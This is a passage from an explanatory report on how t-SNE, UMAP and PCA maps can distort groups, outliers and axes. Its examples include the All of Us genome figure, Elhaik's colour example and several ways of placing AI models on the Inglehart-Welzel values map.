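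Bergam and colleagues also show the converse, that nearly identical data can yield quite different maps. They started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart. By changing the squared distances by no more than about 1%, in ways chosen for the purpose, they got t-SNE to draw a range of very different pictures, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same data. This applies most to data with very many dimensions, where distances tend to be nearly equal already. A value map based on thousands of numbers for each model would therefore be more at risk than one based on answers to ten questions, where distances vary much more. Random errors are also less damaging than changes chosen to produce a particular picture.

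### One added point, and points that don't belong

In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added one point at the average of all 400, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. A PCA map of the same data hardly changed. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. A single extra point affected UMAP less, but several could considerably alter the shapes of its clusters.

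The average point does this damage because in many dimensions it can be the nearest neighbour of every other point. The squared distance from each of the ten models to their average is half the mean squared distance among the ten, counting a model's distance to itself as zero. For the original models that is ½ × (4 × 1 + 5 × 9)/10 = 2.45. This is more than the squared distance of 1 between group-mates, so each model's nearest neighbours are still its group-mates. For the shifted models it is ½ × (4 × 101 + 5 × 109)/10 = 47.45. This is much less than the 101 between group-mates, so the average point becomes the nearest neighbour of all ten.

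At the lowest perplexity, where t-SNE uses only each point's nearest neighbours, the added point then becomes the nearest neighbour of every shifted model, and t-SNE has no information left about the two groups. Bergam and colleagues prove a version of this in which data with a silhouette of 0.42 become indistinguishable from data with no groups. They saw similar damage in practice at ordinary perplexities. A researcher could easily add such a point to a map of models by accident, for example by including the average model as a reference.

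Points that lie far away from everything else cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE pulls them in. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the distance across those other points. They prove that this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 on a t-SNE map with many points, however large it is in the data. In their experiments, the ratio on the map seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points. This happens because each point's probabilities must add up to 1. Even a point a thousand times further away than the rest has to divide that total among some neighbours, so t-SNE has to draw it reasonably close to them.

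They tested this on 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary records, but t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP also hides outliers, and tends to put them inside a cluster where t-SNE leaves them at the edge. If one model answered unlike any other, an auditor would particularly want to know about it, and on either kind of map it could look like an ordinary member of somebody else's group. (The same limit bears on the claim that models as a whole lie outside human values, which has a section of its own below.)

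### The case for t-SNE and UMAP

Bergam and colleagues report that Linderman and Steinerberger, and separately Arora and others, proved that t-SNE will show clusters as separate if they are sufficiently well separated and roughly round in the data. So a properly made t-SNE map that shows no groups is some evidence against strong, compact groups in the data. It isn't conclusive, because other researchers have found real datasets with clear groups that t-SNE fails to show even after careful tuning. Those datasets don't meet the conditions of the proofs.

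The methods also find groups that linear projections miss. Even *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (Irizarry, 2024) credits UMAP with this. Given 5,000 unlabeled images of handwritten digits, UMAP tends to produce ten clusters that match the ten digits, with some images in the wrong cluster. Irizarry considers separation this clear hard or impossible to get from a two-dimensional linear projection.

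Ignoring a constant shift is arguably even useful. If every measurement contains some random error, the noise adds something to every squared distance, because squaring makes every contribution positive and so the errors of two points don't cancel out. With many measurements, it adds nearly the same amount to each squared distance, and a method that ignores a constant shift will remove most of it. Bergam and colleagues accept that the property may have this use and demonstrate it with two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances become almost equal, but the t-SNE map still shows the two real clusters.

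This defence works less well for short questionnaires. If two models have the same true answers to ten questions, and each measured answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors add 5 on average to the squared distance between the models. That amount typically varies by about 2.2 between pairs, compared with only about 0.16 if the same total noise came from 2,000 measurements. With ten questions, the noise isn't a constant shift, so t-SNE can't filter it out, but t-SNE still discards the information about how strong the groups are.

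The proofs also assume that the data contain clusters, so they don't cover data without any. Irizarry generated 100 points from a single bell-shaped distribution over three correlated variables, which has one centre and no groups, and UMAP still split them apart. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) reports a similar result from running UMAP 1,000 times on such a distribution. The map had dense and sparse areas that weren't in the data, and these were nearly the same in every run, so repeating the analysis wouldn't have exposed them. UMAP's designers caution that it tends to find structure in the noise of a dataset.

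### The All of Us figure

The best-known dispute over groups on a UMAP map is about human genomes. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (*Nature*, 2024) described the genomes of 245,388 participants in this US health research programme. One figure showed the participants on a UMAP, coloured in one panel by self-reported race and in another by whether they had described themselves as Hispanic or Latino. Most of the colours appeared as separate islands, some with curved strands between them.

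Critics objected that the picture made race look like a set of distinct biological types. Topos Institute reports that people circulated the figure online to support scientific racism. Nylund and colleagues consider the sharp clusters an artefact of UMAP, and they criticise the plot for not showing how uncertain the positions are.

Irizarry tested the objection on a similar public dataset, using genomes from African Americans, Puerto Ricans, Britons, Spaniards and Yoruba people from Nigeria. UMAP put most African Americans and most Puerto Ricans into two distinct clusters, though some people from each population fell in the other's cluster. On a PCA map of the same genomes, both populations lay between the European and West African ends of the horizontal axis, with no clear break between them. African Americans were on average closer to the West African end. Irizarry concludes that UMAP probably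 exaggerated the separation.

A PCA map without a gap doesn't prove that the data have no clusters, because there may be a gap in a direction the map doesn't show. *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* (Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from 230,016 unrelated participants, using about two million genetic variants, five principal components and separate estimates of each person's ancestry. Participants varied along gradients within the self-reported groups instead of forming discrete clusters. Hispanic or Latino participants filled nearly the whole triangle between African, European and Native American ancestry. Differences within racial and ethnic groups accounted for 93.4% of the genetic variance.

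Gouveia and colleagues also explain why a linear method suits these data. When populations mix, the frequencies of genetic variants in their descendants are a weighted average of those in the ancestral populations. PCA preserves weighted averages, so it places a person with half of each ancestry about halfway between the two populations. Neighbour embeddings do not preserve weighted averages. De Bodt and colleagues note that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two, and they accept that these methods can exaggerate the separation between groups.

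UMAP didn't create the whole pattern, though. Gouveia and colleagues put the average genetic difference between two of the self-reported groups at 0.042, which is roughly the share of variance due to group membership. For two groups of equal size, that would give a silhouette of about 0.04, the same as for the ten models after the shift. In both cases, the map makes a small but real difference look like a wide gap. Genetic differences this small can still let a computer predict group membership quite well if they are spread over enough variants.

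The investigators' paper contains much of the answer to the critics. The third panel of the figure shows each participant's ancestry as continuous proportions of six ancestral groups, which makes the mixing visible. The investigators also assigned participants to ancestry categories with a classifier that used 16 principal components instead of the flat map, so the paper's medical results don't depend on where anyone's dot fell. But people shared the clusters without the third panel, and a reader who saw only the first two panels couldn't have told that the boundaries were blurred.

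Some groups on a UMAP of genomes are real. In *UMAP reveals cryptic population structure and phenotype heterogeneity in large genomic cohorts*, Diaz-Papkovich, Anderson-Trocmé and colleagues (2019) used UMAP to find subpopulations among Hispanic Americans that earlier work had overlooked. De Bodt and colleagues likewise found that small clusters on their t-SNE map of 3,450 genomes were single families of parents and siblings.

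### Groups of models and groups of countries

Most published maps of model values use PCA or similar methods, so they avoid the worst of these problems. Allowing for any stretching of the axes, an orthogonal PCA map never exaggerates a distance, so it can't create a gap that isn't in the data. If a wide empty band separates two groups of dots, every model on one side differs from every model on the other. This isn't guaranteed for a neighbour embedding, such as Zhang and colleagues' UMAP of models and survey respondents.

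But PCA can make a group look much tighter than it is. Suppose a map shows two groups of three models, with dots about 0.5 apart within a group and about 3 apart between groups. The silhouette on the map is (3 − 0.5)/3 = 0.83. Now suppose every pair of models also differs by 3 in the directions the map leaves out. The real distances are then √(0.5² + 3²) = 3.04 within a group and √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 between groups, and the silhouette is 0.28. The gap is real, but two models in the same group are 72% as far apart as two models in different groups. An auditor who tested one model from each group would learn that the groups differ on whatever the map measures, but would not learn much about the four untested models.

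PCA can also merge groups that are separate in the data. In de Bodt and colleagues' PCA of human genomes, one population overlapped with others along the first two directions but separated from them along the third. A single cluster on a map of model values could likewise contain two separate groups of models.

With only a few dozen dots, some gaps and clusters will appear by chance, and people tend to see clusters in random scatter. Clusters also depend on which models are included. Versions of one model that share most of their training will usually answer alike, so including six of them will usually produce a cluster. OpenAI made all five models on Tao and colleagues' map, so if their dots cluster together, that is evidence about OpenAI and not about AI models in general.

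Tunguz suggests that models sit together because they share training data and had similar human labellers. Even if a group is real, the map alone can't show that this is the cause, because the group would look the same if it came from a common wording of the questions or a shared habit of choosing moderate answers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the training or the questions and see whether the group remains.

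Groups of countries need further caution because each dot is an average over thousands of people. Suppose that answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1 in two countries, and that the national averages are 0.2 apart. With 3,500 respondents in each country, chance would typically move each average by only about 0.02, so the difference is well established. Yet if the answers follow a bell curve, the two populations overlap by 92%. A group of countries on a map can therefore reflect real differences between averages, even though a typical citizen of one of them is nearly as likely to answer like someone from outside the group as like someone within it. A model that lands among those countries matches their average on the two axes, but its position is weak evidence of which people it resembles.

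## Stability: how settings and random starts change the picture

Two analysts can run t-SNE or UMAP on the same answer vectors and get different maps. They may have chosen different settings, or the program may have started from a different layout and made different random choices. Adding a few more models can also rearrange the rest. PCA has no perplexity to choose and no starting layout, because a computer can calculate its solution exactly. It gives the same map every time for the same data, apart from mirror images, but its axes still depend on which points are included (see the next section).

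### Perplexity, neighbours and minimum distance

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tested t-SNE on simple artificial data whose true shape was known, first on two well-separated groups of points. The maps showed both groups at perplexities from 5 to 50, the range that van der Maaten and Hinton suggest, although the groups' shapes varied a lot. At perplexity 2, small local variations dominated the map. At 100, which was too high for the number of points, the groups merged.

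Another of their examples has no groups, only 500 points drawn at random from a single bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 30 the points spread almost evenly over the page, but at perplexity 2 they seemed to form dramatic clusters. A perplexity of 2 in effect gives each point only two neighbours. Random data always contain some pairs and trios that lie slightly closer together than the rest, and the program pulls these into clumps.

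A perplexity that suits one dataset can fail on a larger one with the same shape. Wattenberg and colleagues made three groups of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The map showed the difference in distance well at perplexity 50, but at lower values the groups looked equally far apart. When they increased each group to 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result.

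The ten models from section 3, in two groups of five, show how much the perplexity setting matters when there are few points. For the same set of answers, the ideal t-SNE map puts the groups 4.6 units apart at perplexity 5 but only 1.3 units apart at perplexity 8. At perplexity 8, each model's probability for a group-mate is only 2.7 times its probability for an outsider, which gives a gap of 1.3 because 1 + 1.3² = 2.7. As the perplexity approaches 9, the number of other models, every model counts equally as a neighbour of every other and the gap vanishes. As it approaches 4, the number of group-mates, the gap grows without limit.

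UMAP's number of neighbours has a similar effect. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, warns that low values tend to break a map into many small pieces. It shows this with points scattered at random through a cube, where low values produce structure that isn't in the data. UMAP's minimum distance controls how tightly dots can pack on the page. Viewers read tight packing as similarity, so a lower minimum distance can make the same models look more alike, even though the setting plays no part in finding neighbours and the paper calls it "essentially aesthetic".

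These errors can occur even with simple data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that badly chosen settings can make t-SNE and UMAP produce misleading pictures of a mammoth, a shape with only three dimensions.

### Where the dots start

Both programs improve the fit in small steps and can settle on a layout that isn't the best possible one. The layout they reach depends on where the dots start. Near neighbours pull strongly on each other, but distant groups hardly affect one another, so two groups that belong side by side may well stay apart if they start on opposite sides of the page.

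In 2019, Becht and colleagues concluded that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, pointed out that the two methods had different starting points. The t-SNE programs started with the dots scattered at random, while UMAP started from a rough map made by Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that lays out a network of neighbours by an exact calculation.

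Kobak and Linderman first tested both programs on 7,000 points arranged in a circle. From a random start, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP drew a tangled web with several tears. From an informative start, meaning a rough map made by PCA or Laplacian eigenmaps, both recovered the circle. They then repeated Becht and colleagues' comparison on the same three sets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells:

| Program and start | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
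|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, informative | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, informative | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |

Each entry lists correlations for the three datasets in turn. The first column of numbers compares distances on the map with distances in the full space. The second compares a map of 200,000 randomly chosen cells with the map of the whole dataset.

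The start mattered much more than the choice of program. Some of the improvement in the last column may come from giving every run nearly the same start, which would make the maps agree even if the start were wrong. But the informative start also improved the match with the original distances, so it carried information about the data. The match was still poor for the third dataset, at about 0.3 for both programs.

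Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, argue that a random start is more arbitrary than a PCA start, even though a PCA start might impose PCA's picture on the result. With a random start, they note, the arrangement of clusters often depends on the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They also found that an informative start doesn't lead t-SNE to a worse solution.

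UMAP makes further random choices after the start. Calculating how every dot should push away every other would be slow, so at each step the program pushes a dot away from a few others picked at random. *ibUMAP* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result depends on the order of these picks. Its alternative method calculates the pushes from all the dots at once and moves the dots together, which makes runs more alike but somewhat less accurate. An analyst can also get the same map every time by fixing the seed, but this only hides the variation, since another seed might have given a different map.

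### Which points go in

In section 3, adding a single point erased two clusters from a t-SNE map. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) gives a practical example with UMAP maps of language models' internal states. The researchers fitted UMAP to random samples drawn from 5.8 million points. Many of the maps fitted to 100,000 points had no outliers, but nearly every map fitted to 500,000 had extreme outliers that squeezed most of the other points into one small cluster. The researchers plotted 500,000 points in both cases, so the difference came from the points used for fitting.

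They suspect that a few unusual points cause the outliers whenever the sample includes them. If only 30 of the 5.8 million points were unusual, a sample of 500,000 would include at least one of them 93% of the time, and a sample of 100,000 would do so 41% of the time.

UMAP layouts can be stable when the sample is large. UMAP's designers fitted it to random subsamples of a dataset of a million cells and found that 5% of the cells, or 50,000 points, gave nearly the same layout as the full set. But no one could plot nearly that many AI models.

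### When every run agrees

The 1,000 UMAP maps of a single bell-shaped distribution in section 3 come from a larger study, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*. Nylund, Correll and Padilla ran UMAP on 31 datasets of between 100 and 11 million points, with its default settings of 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1. They made 1,000 maps of most datasets, and 10 or 100 maps of each of the largest. To compare two maps, they shifted, turned and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining gaps between matching dots. This measure, the Procrustes distance, ignores differences that don't matter, such as one map being upside down.

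Stability varied greatly between datasets. For one set of 200 points arranged in circles, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts using identical settings could have disagreed about how many groups there were. The bell-shaped distribution produced nearly the same false pattern in every run.

Rerunning UMAP changes only the program's random choices. The random scatter in the data stays the same, so if UMAP shows that scatter as structure once, it can do so every time. Nylund and colleagues warn that an analyst who knows about UMAP's randomness and checks several runs may wrongly conclude that patterns that appear in all of them must be real.

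Rerunning a map with different random seeds can show that a gap between two groups of models is unreliable, but it can't show that the gap is real. If the gap disappears in half the runs, nobody should rely on a map that shows it. If it appears in all of them, the seed isn't the cause, but the gap could still come from noise in the answers, the settings or the choice of models.

When runs disagree, that counts only against the map, because the structure itself may be real. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped points along a trefoil knot, which is a single closed loop. In five runs at perplexity 2, t-SNE drew an unbroken circle twice and broke the loop in a different way in each of the other three. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave the same picture.

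Nylund and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the data before each run and taking each dot's median position across runs. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on the maps' average quality. Larger amounts made the maps worse at keeping near neighbours together.

### Picking a map that suits the claim

*DumbleDR* (2021) notes that t-SNE's inventors invite users to try various settings and pick the map they prefer. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) points out that without a known right answer, users have no objective standard for choosing.

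Suppose a company wants to show that its models have distinctive values, and 5% of maps would set those models apart by chance alone. If the maps varied independently, an analyst who tried 20 combinations of settings and seeds would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one such map. The real chance is lower because maps with similar settings tend to look alike, but it can still be well above 5%. Readers who see only the published map can't know how many others the analyst rejected.

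This can happen without any dishonesty. De Bodt and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer maps that "catch the eye", and that clear separation between groups is part of the appeal. Other methods explicitly aim for the expected result. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) offers two scores for how well a program's neighbour lists match a set of labels, and analysts can tune the settings to raise them. The scores help explain why known groups don't appear on a map. But an analyst who tuned a map until the models separated by developer couldn't then cite it as evidence that developers' models differ.

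### Are the defaults good enough?

If all analysts used the default settings and an informative start, they would have much less room to search for a convenient map and would avoid the clumps that appear at perplexity 2. De Bodt and colleagues recommend defaults for technical settings, such as those that control how the program moves the dots, but they advise analysts to vary the number of neighbours and report the range they tried.

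Default settings don't prevent a program from fitting noise. Lin and Fukuyama (2024), in *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, argue that a good map should match the signal, meaning the pattern without the noise. In one simulation, they placed 500 points on two interlocked rings, then added seven extra dimensions and random noise. They ran t-SNE 40 times at each perplexity and scored how well the maps preserved neighbours. The best perplexity was 40, within the usual range, when they compared the maps with the noisy data, but 80 when they compared them with the true rings. Of the two best maps, only the one at perplexity 80 separated the rings.

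Across all the simulated and real datasets tested, the perplexity that best preserved the signal was between 60 and 120, always above the usual range. UMAP's default of 15 neighbours also caused errors. On a map of 2,600 blood cells, it split one loose group of dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, across two clusters. A map with 70 neighbours separated them less.

The size of this effect depends on how much of the data counts as signal. For real data, Lin and Fukuyama treated the first few principal components as the signal. For one set of cells, the best perplexity was 120 with five components and 60 with ten. Still, the effect went in the same direction in their simulations, where they knew the signal exactly.

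Default settings don't guarantee a stable map. UMAP uses an informative start by default, but Nylund and colleagues still found datasets whose clusters changed between runs. Standard settings limit cherry-picking, and an informative start makes the overall arrangement more trustworthy, but small clusters need separate evidence.

### Maps with few points

By default, UMAP links each point to its 15 nearest neighbours. That is 63% of the other points in a set of 25 models, but 0.15% in a dataset of 10,000 cells. If one model is removed, an average of 15 of the remaining 24 have to replace a neighbour. Removing one cell also affects an average of 15 others, but nearly all of the 9,999 remaining neighbour lists stay the same.

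Guidelines for perplexity don't transfer to such small sets either. With 25 models the perplexity can't exceed 24, which rules out more than half of the usual range and all the values that Lin and Fukuyama found best. Kobak and Berens suggest about 1% of the number of points for large sets of cells, but for 25 models that would be 0.25, below the minimum of 1. Van der Hoorn and colleagues note that such rules sometimes contradict each other and don't suit every size of dataset. An analyst with few models has little room between a low perplexity, which can turn noise into clumps, and a high one, which can erase real groups.

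Noise is also a bigger problem with few points. UMAP's designers say that false structure tends to fade as the amount of data grows, and they advise extra care with fewer than 500 points, where UMAP's approximations can produce poor layouts. A map of about 100 countries is somewhat more reliable than one of 25 models because it has more points and each is an average over thousands of people, which removes most of the random sampling error.

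Zhang and colleagues' UMAP is much larger, because about 95,000 survey respondents determine its layout. They argue that every model evaluation is reproducible because the human data fix the map. Fixing the map lets them compare models on it, but doesn't show that a map with another seed or number of neighbours would give the same results. They use the map to measure each model's radius, its distance from the human centre and its direction from that centre. All three measurements could change with the settings, but the distances they calculate in the ten-dimensional space would not.

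## Axes: whether the directions mean what their labels say

PCA finds directions but doesn't name them. A researcher looks at which questions weigh most in a direction and chooses words to summarize them, such as "traditional" and "secular-rational" for the two ends of an axis. That summary can be wrong even if the PCA was calculated correctly.

### How PCA chooses a direction

PCA starts from the correlations between questions. A direction is a set of weights, one per question, whose squares add up to 1. If the answers are standardised and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between questions i and j, the variance of people's positions along the direction is

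variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ rᵢⱼ

The first direction uses the weights that make this sum as large as possible. Questions whose answers rise and fall together get large weights in the same direction because their terms in the sum reinforce one another.

Suppose a survey has two sets of five standardised questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between questions in the same set and 0.2 between questions in different sets. The first direction weights all ten equally and has a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 4. The second weights one set positively and the other negatively, and has a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.2 = 2. Each question has a variance of 1, so the total is 10, and the two directions "explain" 40% and 20% of it.

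"Explain" here means only that the map retains this share of the variance. Even if ten questions were unrelated, any two directions would together account for 20% of it. The World Values Survey Association says that the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map account for more than 70% of the variance between countries, which is far above 20%. But that figure describes national averages. Suppose that a fifth of the variance in people's answers lies between countries, and that the differences within countries follow no pattern. The axes would then capture 70% of that fifth and 20% of the rest, or 30% in all.

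In the example with two sets of questions, each axis combines both sets. If the first set is about religion and authority and the second is about trust and tolerance, a researcher might call the first axis "modern values" and struggle to name the second. Turning both axes by 45 degrees makes one the average of the first set and the other the average of the second. The dots stay the same distances apart and the map still retains 60% of the variance, but both axes are now easy to name. Varimax rotation, a standard procedure, looks for an angle at which each question weighs heavily on one axis and lightly on the other.

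### Waves and horseshoes

Starting in 1978, the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues ran PCA on gene frequencies from many places and coloured geographic maps by each component. The maps showed gradients and waves across whole continents, which they interpreted as traces of particular ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that PCA produces the same shapes whenever nearby places are more alike than distant ones. The blog post *Sines of expansion* (2008) explains that if similarity falls steadily with distance, the components are sine and cosine waves, whatever the history. It adds that the migrations may still have happened, but that PCA maps are a poor way to detect them.

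Waves like these can turn up on a map of values too, with no geography involved. Take ten yes-or-no questions, ordered from the one that countries accept first as they modernise to the one they accept last. Of eleven countries, one says yes to none of the questions, the next to the first question only, and so on up to a country that says yes to all ten. The countries differ in one way only, which is how far along the sequence they are. PCA on these answers still produces two substantial axes, explaining 62% and 16% of the variance. It places three of the countries at:

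no to everything: (−1.48, 0.73)

yes to the first five: (0, −0.76)

yes to everything: (1.48, 0.73)

The eleven dots form an arch. The horizontal axis follows the sequence as half a cosine wave. The vertical axis is a full wave, high at both ends and low in the middle, and for these data it can be calculated exactly from the horizontal position. The most and least modern countries share nothing except being at the ends of the sequence, so a researcher trying to name the vertical axis would find no other trait that they share and the middle countries lack.

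Holmes, Diaconis and Goel (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain such curves mathematically, using 2005 votes in the US House of Representatives. They used multidimensional scaling, which places points to reproduce the distances in the data. Its classical version gives the same map as PCA when those distances are ordinary straight-line distances. Holmes and colleagues show that a single hidden ordering of the politicians is enough to produce a horseshoe if the data accurately record only the distances between similar politicians. De Bodt and colleagues also warn that horseshoes may have no scientific meaning.

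A curved pattern doesn't prove that the second axis is meaningless, since two real traits can also have a curved relationship. Other methods can help because they divide the same pattern differently. *Analysis of Population Structure*, a 2010 paper, simulated populations spaced along a line that exchanged migrants with their neighbours. Two alternatives to PCA described each individual as a mixture of the gene frequencies at the two ends of the line, which a reader would have named quite differently from a gradient or a wave. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) instead built the similarity of neighbouring places into the model, so that it wouldn't appear as a component.

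### Elhaik's colours

Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, argues that researchers can get almost any conclusion from PCA by choosing whom to sample. The simplest demonstration uses colours in place of populations. Red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0), blue is (0, 0, 1) and black is (0, 0, 0), so black is 1 away from each of the others. When the samples are the same size, PCA places the three primary colours at the corners of a triangle and black at its centre, 0.82 from each corner, so a geneticist might conclude that black is a mixture of all three.

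Elhaik then imagines rival research teams that study the origin of black with different samples. With 200 black samples and ten of each other colour, black stays in the centre. When one team drops five of the ten blue samples, black moves close to blue. The calculated distance between them on the map falls from 0.82 to 0.07, although no colour has changed.

The jump is so large because the three possible directions hold similar shares of the variance. With ten samples of each primary colour, the shares are 35%, 35% and 30%, so which direction the two-dimensional map omits is nearly arbitrary. Halving the blue sample reduces the variance along the direction that separates blue from black, so PCA omits almost exactly that direction. The effect depends on the groups' relative sizes, since Elhaik also found that increasing every group's sample in the same proportion changes nothing.

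The same thing happened with real human genomes. In one PCA, with 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 Asians and 20 Oceanians, East Asians looked like a mixture of the other three groups. In another, with 10 Europeans and 15 Asians, Europeans lay between Africans and East Asians. The same group of Mexican Americans looked close to Europeans in one plot and like a European-Asian mixture in another. Elhaik concluded that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need to be re-evaluated.

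*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, posted on GitHub by dshriner, reworks the colour example and separates two steps that the criticism treats as one. PCA first rotates the axes so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated, which loses no information. With all three components, black is 1 away from every other colour, no matter how many samples of each there are. The distortion comes from the second step, which drops a component. Elhaik's example is therefore a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from two axes, but not PCA itself.

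Geneticists also have a theory of what the positions mean. *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) shows that they follow from the average time since each pair of genomes last shared an ancestor. The positions therefore have a definite genetic meaning, but different histories can produce the same positions. To partly correct for uneven samples, *The peruvian genome project* weighted each group in inverse proportion to its sample size and repeated the analysis on resampled data. Weighting the colours this way would put black back in the centre, although someone would still have to decide which colours to include.

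William Amos of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in the study, told Technology Networks in *Flaws in popular genetic method identified* that researchers who run PCA several times will be tempted to keep the plot with the best story. Bryn Mawr College (2026) announced a paper by two of its faculty and their colleagues reporting that PCA on fossil shapes fails to recover how early human species are related.

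In 2024 Mohseni and Elhaik extended Elhaik's criticism to physical anthropology. One reviewer agreed with the main point but said that most founders of that field's methods already knew it. eLife retracted the paper a year later. According to Behrens (2025), in *Retraction*, Elhaik could no longer verify its findings, while Mohseni disagreed with the decision. The retraction doesn't affect the 2022 result about colours, which anyone can check by hand. The estimate of how many studies need re-evaluation is weaker because it counts papers that used PCA plots even if their conclusions don't depend on them.

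On a map of model values fitted to individual survey respondents, a country with twice as many respondents as another has twice the influence on the axes. If an analyst averages each country's respondents first, Iceland counts as much as India. Buyl and colleagues fitted their axes to 19 models, so adding ten more from one developer could turn the axes towards whatever distinguishes that developer's models.

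### Three ways to build the Inglehart-Welzel map

The usual version of the Inglehart-Welzel map uses ten questions, five for each axis. The traditional versus secular-rational axis uses the importance of God, respect for authority, national pride, whether abortion is justifiable, and an index of qualities children should learn. The survival versus self-expression axis uses happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and an index of national goals that contrasts order and stable prices with free speech and having a say. Abortion and homosexuality are on different axes, so a model's permissive answers to these two questions move it towards both the secular-rational and self-expression ends.

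Three 2026 papers each placed AI models on the map differently. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad) averaged each country's answers and then ran PCA on the averages. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues) ran PCA on individual respondents' answers and applied varimax, which is closer to what Tao and colleagues did. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp) gave every component the same weight.

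| | PCA on country averages | PCA on respondents | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the weights | How 88 countries' averages vary together | How individuals' answers vary together | A rule chosen in advance |
| Rotation | None described | Varimax | None needed |
| A score of 1 on a question | One standard deviation of country averages | One standard deviation of individuals | One standard deviation of individuals |
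| Last step | Multiply by 1.81 and 1.61, then add 0.38 and −0.01 | The same | None |

Averaging answers by country first makes a model appear further from the centre, because country averages vary less than individual answers. Suppose that the average answer on the importance of God is 7, with a standard deviation of 3 among individuals and 2 among countries (invented figures). A model that answers 1 then scores −2 on the individual scale and −3 on the country scale.

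Both PCA versions end with the same constants, but their map units may not be the same, because the constants convert one particular pair of sums into the published coordinates. PCA on country averages produces different sums with a different spread, and without a rotation its axes may also point in different directions within the plane. Nguyen and Ahmad's dot for GPT-4o lies less than half a map unit from the position they quote from Tao and colleagues, which is somewhat reassuring, but one point of agreement can't show that the two maps match elsewhere.

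Nguyen and Ahmad also left out countries with missing data for any of the ten questions, including several in Europe. That left 88 countries, compared with 107 on Tao and colleagues' map. When every country counts once, losing part of one region changes the correlations that PCA uses to build its axes. Elhaik demonstrated this problem with colours.

Equal weights avoid that problem because they aren't fitted to a sample, but someone still has to decide what counts as one component. Daryani and colleagues split the question about children into four components (independence, determination, religious faith and obedience), which brings their total to thirteen. Under the usual division, eight of the thirteen belong to the traditional versus secular-rational axis, so this one question supplies half of that axis. If the four were combined into a single index, the question would be one of five equal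 components and supply a fifth. A change of one standard deviation in that index would move a dot by 0.2, whereas a change of one standard deviation in each of the four separate components moves it by 0.5. Neither figure is more correct, and the axis has the same label in both cases.

Nine of the 40 countries in that study lacked data for one or more components. Daryani and colleagues scored each of these countries on its remaining components, and used the same components to score the models they compared with it. This keeps each comparison fair, but it also gives the axis a slightly different meaning for those nine countries.

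How the axes are built can change a conclusion about a country. Daryani and colleagues looked for countries whose values had moved one way and then turned back, and found seven candidates. They checked these against two other indices of similar values, by the political scientist Christian Welzel. They scored each country's path by dividing its net movement by its total length, so a straight line scores 1. Six of the paths still bent, with scores from 0.13 for Indonesia to 0.70 for South Korea. Vietnam scored 0.97, so the thirteen components probably produced its apparent reversal, and they reclassified it as ambiguous.

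### Do the questions mean the same thing in every country?

All three recipes assume that a question measures the same value wherever people answer it. Signing a petition is routine in some countries and dangerous in others, so someone who has never signed one may care little about taking part in politics, or may live under a government that punishes people for signing.

Statisticians test this assumption by checking for measurement invariance, which has three levels. At the first, the same questions group together in every country. At the second, each question is related to the underlying value equally strongly in every country. At the third, people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answer on average, whatever their country. Comparing countries' averages, as the map does, normally requires all three.

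In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), Alemán and Woods applied tests of this kind to the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. They found that answers to the questions behind each dimension correlate as intended in only a few rich, post-industrial democracies. Elsewhere, two people with the same score may have little in common, and a difference between two countries' scores may come from the questions rather than the countries' values.

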